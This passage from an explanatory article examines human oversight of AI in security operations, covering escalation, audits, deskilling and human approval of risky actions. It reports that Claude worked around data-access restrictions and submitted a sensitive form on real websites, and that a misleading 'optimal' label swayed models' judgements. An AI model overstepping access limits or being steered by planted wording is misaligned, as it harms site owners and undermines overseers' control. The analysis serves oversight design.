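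*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 items closer to security work, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of them, and groups of three people on 62.5%. On 12.7% of all items the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing correctly between them would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the score averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was higher.

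The confidence scores in that study gave some indication of which answers were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But many of the questions that were hard for the AI were probably hard for people too, so passing them to a person would often have replaced one wrong answer with another.

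A confidence score can also be accurate on average without helping a team choose which alerts to escalate. An AI that reports 90% confidence on every alert and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its identical scores can't show which alerts it is more likely to have wrong. Before relying on escalation, a security team should run the AI on past alerts with known outcomes and check how many of its errors fall among the least confident ones. It should also have analysts judge those alerts without the AI's help, to see whether they do better.

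### Independent judgement and audits

When analysts judge alerts independently, their disagreements with the AI show which cases need another look, without relying on the AI's confidence. Suppose analysts at the invented centre label 80% of alerts correctly without help, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Out of 1,000 alerts, they and the AI will agree on the right label for 720, agree on the wrong label for 20 and disagree on 260. The AI is right in 180 of the disagreements, so a reviewer who always sided with it would end up with 900 correct labels, the same as the AI alone. To beat the AI, the reviewer must choose the right label in more than 69% of the disagreements.

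In the study by Shi and colleagues, people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, whereas about 13% would be expected if their errors were unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always agree, so these shared errors would never reach a reviewer who sees only disagreements.

In the study, a person was a more useful second judge than a second AI, though replacing the person with an AI could save a great deal of labour. Picking the better answer on every test item would have scored 74.9% when choosing between Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% when choosing between people and either model. The second AI added less because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

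The analyst and the AI also have to label each alert without seeing the other's label. In the redesigned diagnostic trial, GPT-4 often repeated the clinician's diagnoses when it had seen them first. The main drawback of independent judgement is that analysts must work through every alert themselves before the reviewer starts.

Audits take far less work but catch fewer mistakes. If the AI has made the same mistake on ten alerts and the invented centre checks a random 5% of all alerts, the sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.95^10). It has only a 5% chance of including a mistake that the AI makes once. Audits are therefore better for finding recurring faults than for stopping a particular error. They suit actions that the team can undo, such as moving an email to quarantine.

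### What average accuracy leaves out

It may be worth keeping a person involved even if the AI is more accurate on average. The clearest reason is that some errors are rare but very harmful. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. At that rate, a system that dismissed every alert would be 99.99% accurate but would miss every attack.

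Attackers also write some of what a defensive AI reads, including emails, file names and log entries. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had language models choose and rate defences for seven kinds of attack. The models rated a poor strategy much higher when it was labelled "optimal". The researchers changed the labels themselves, so this wasn't a test against a real attacker, but it shows that wording alone can sway a model's judgement. Wording can mislead people too, as phishing does. A person is useful here mainly because the same trick may not fool both the person and the model.

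The AI may lack context that an analyst has. A login at three in the morning looks suspicious unless the analyst knows that a colleague had planned maintenance for that night. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites earlier field studies showing that security work depends on this kind of unwritten knowledge. A team can supply some of this context by giving the AI its maintenance calendar, but staff won't have written everything down.

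Someone must also answer for what the system does. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) proposes a design in which AI assists analysts but people remain accountable. Separately, the system must stay within its operator's legal authority. A monitoring company may have a customer's permission to watch a server but not to shut it down, even when its AI correctly identifies an attack.

Agents sometimes exceed their authority. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted in ways nobody had intended on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form, for example, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. An agent that works around a restriction may still finish its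 task correctly, so a score for correct answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

A human approver might have stopped some of these actions, but a technical limit can work without anyone having to notice a bad request. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Passive approval and loss of skill

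These reasons for keeping people involved assume they will notice when something is wrong, but approval can become a habit. In the student hacking contest, players who simply approved the assistant's next step typically did so within 14 seconds. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts who face constant false alarms start to skim alerts by severity or suppress whole categories.

Seeing an AI's answers can also make people worse at catching its errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who worked without help were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for people who saw three possible answers from the model. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both groups. People without help recognised 89.7% of unsafe agent plans, while those who saw the model's suggestions recognised 81.2%. The raters were paid online workers, and the researchers caution that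 these comparisons don't establish cause. The result is still worrying, because a human approver's job is to recognise unsafe plans.

People may also lose skill if they rely on AI for long enough. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, sometimes with AI that highlights possible growths. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies without AI, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

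The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the patients or something else at the centres may have changed between the periods. Sánchez's review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after working with AI.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

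| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times as high afterwards, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a fall of about five percentage points in their detection rate is still possible. The Polish study's estimate of 0.69 lies outside this range, but its interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with it. The two studies are therefore compatible with a modest loss of skill among experienced doctors, or with a loss that occurs only in some workplaces.

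Neither study involved security analysts, whose work is very different from watching a video for growths. The risk of security analysts losing skill probably depends on the arrangement. With escalation or audit, they see few routine alerts and may get out of practice. Independent judgement keeps them practising on every alert but takes a lot of their time. A less time-consuming precaution is to have analysts judge a small share of alerts before they see the AI's label, which would also show whether their unassisted accuracy is falling.

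### Improving answers and limiting harm

A person can improve an AI's answers, limit the harm it does, or both. For example, an analyst can improve answers by correcting wrong labels and limit harm by stopping an AI agent from shutting down a hospital server. The accuracy trials described so far mainly test whether people improve answers. If people using the AI score below the AI alone, that is good evidence against having them revise every answer, but weak evidence against letting them block dangerous actions.

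A human reviewer can make an AI agent less accurate and still save money. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 10,000 actions, one of which would cause a $5 million outage. A reviewer has a 50% chance of stopping that action but blocks 200 good ones, at a cost of $100 each. Reviewing every action for a minute at $60 an hour costs $10,000. In total, the reviewer costs $30,000 and lowers the agent's accuracy by about two percentage points, but prevents an expected loss of $2.5 million. The reviewer would be worth the cost even with a 1% chance of stopping the outage.

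An ordinary trial would probably miss this benefit. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a trial with 1,000 actions has only about a 10% chance of including one. The researchers would see the good actions the reviewer blocked, and would probably conclude that the reviewer made things worse.

Researchers can test harm limitation by planting dangerous actions, much as Bono planted wrong verdicts in the phishing trial. They can measure how many the reviewers stop, how quickly they stop them and how many harmless actions they block. One weakness of these tests is that reviewers who see a dangerous action every hour may stay more alert than those who see one a year. A company could reduce this problem by occasionally planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in its everyday work.

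The two jobs also need different arrangements. To get better answers, the AI should pass people the cases they are likely to judge better than it does. To limit harm, it should show them the actions with the worst possible consequences, even when it is very confident. The invented security centre could let the AI close most alerts by itself and escalate the uncertain ones, but require a person's approval before it disconnects a server or deletes an account. If only ten such actions came up each day, the reviewer could spend several minutes on each instead of a few seconds.
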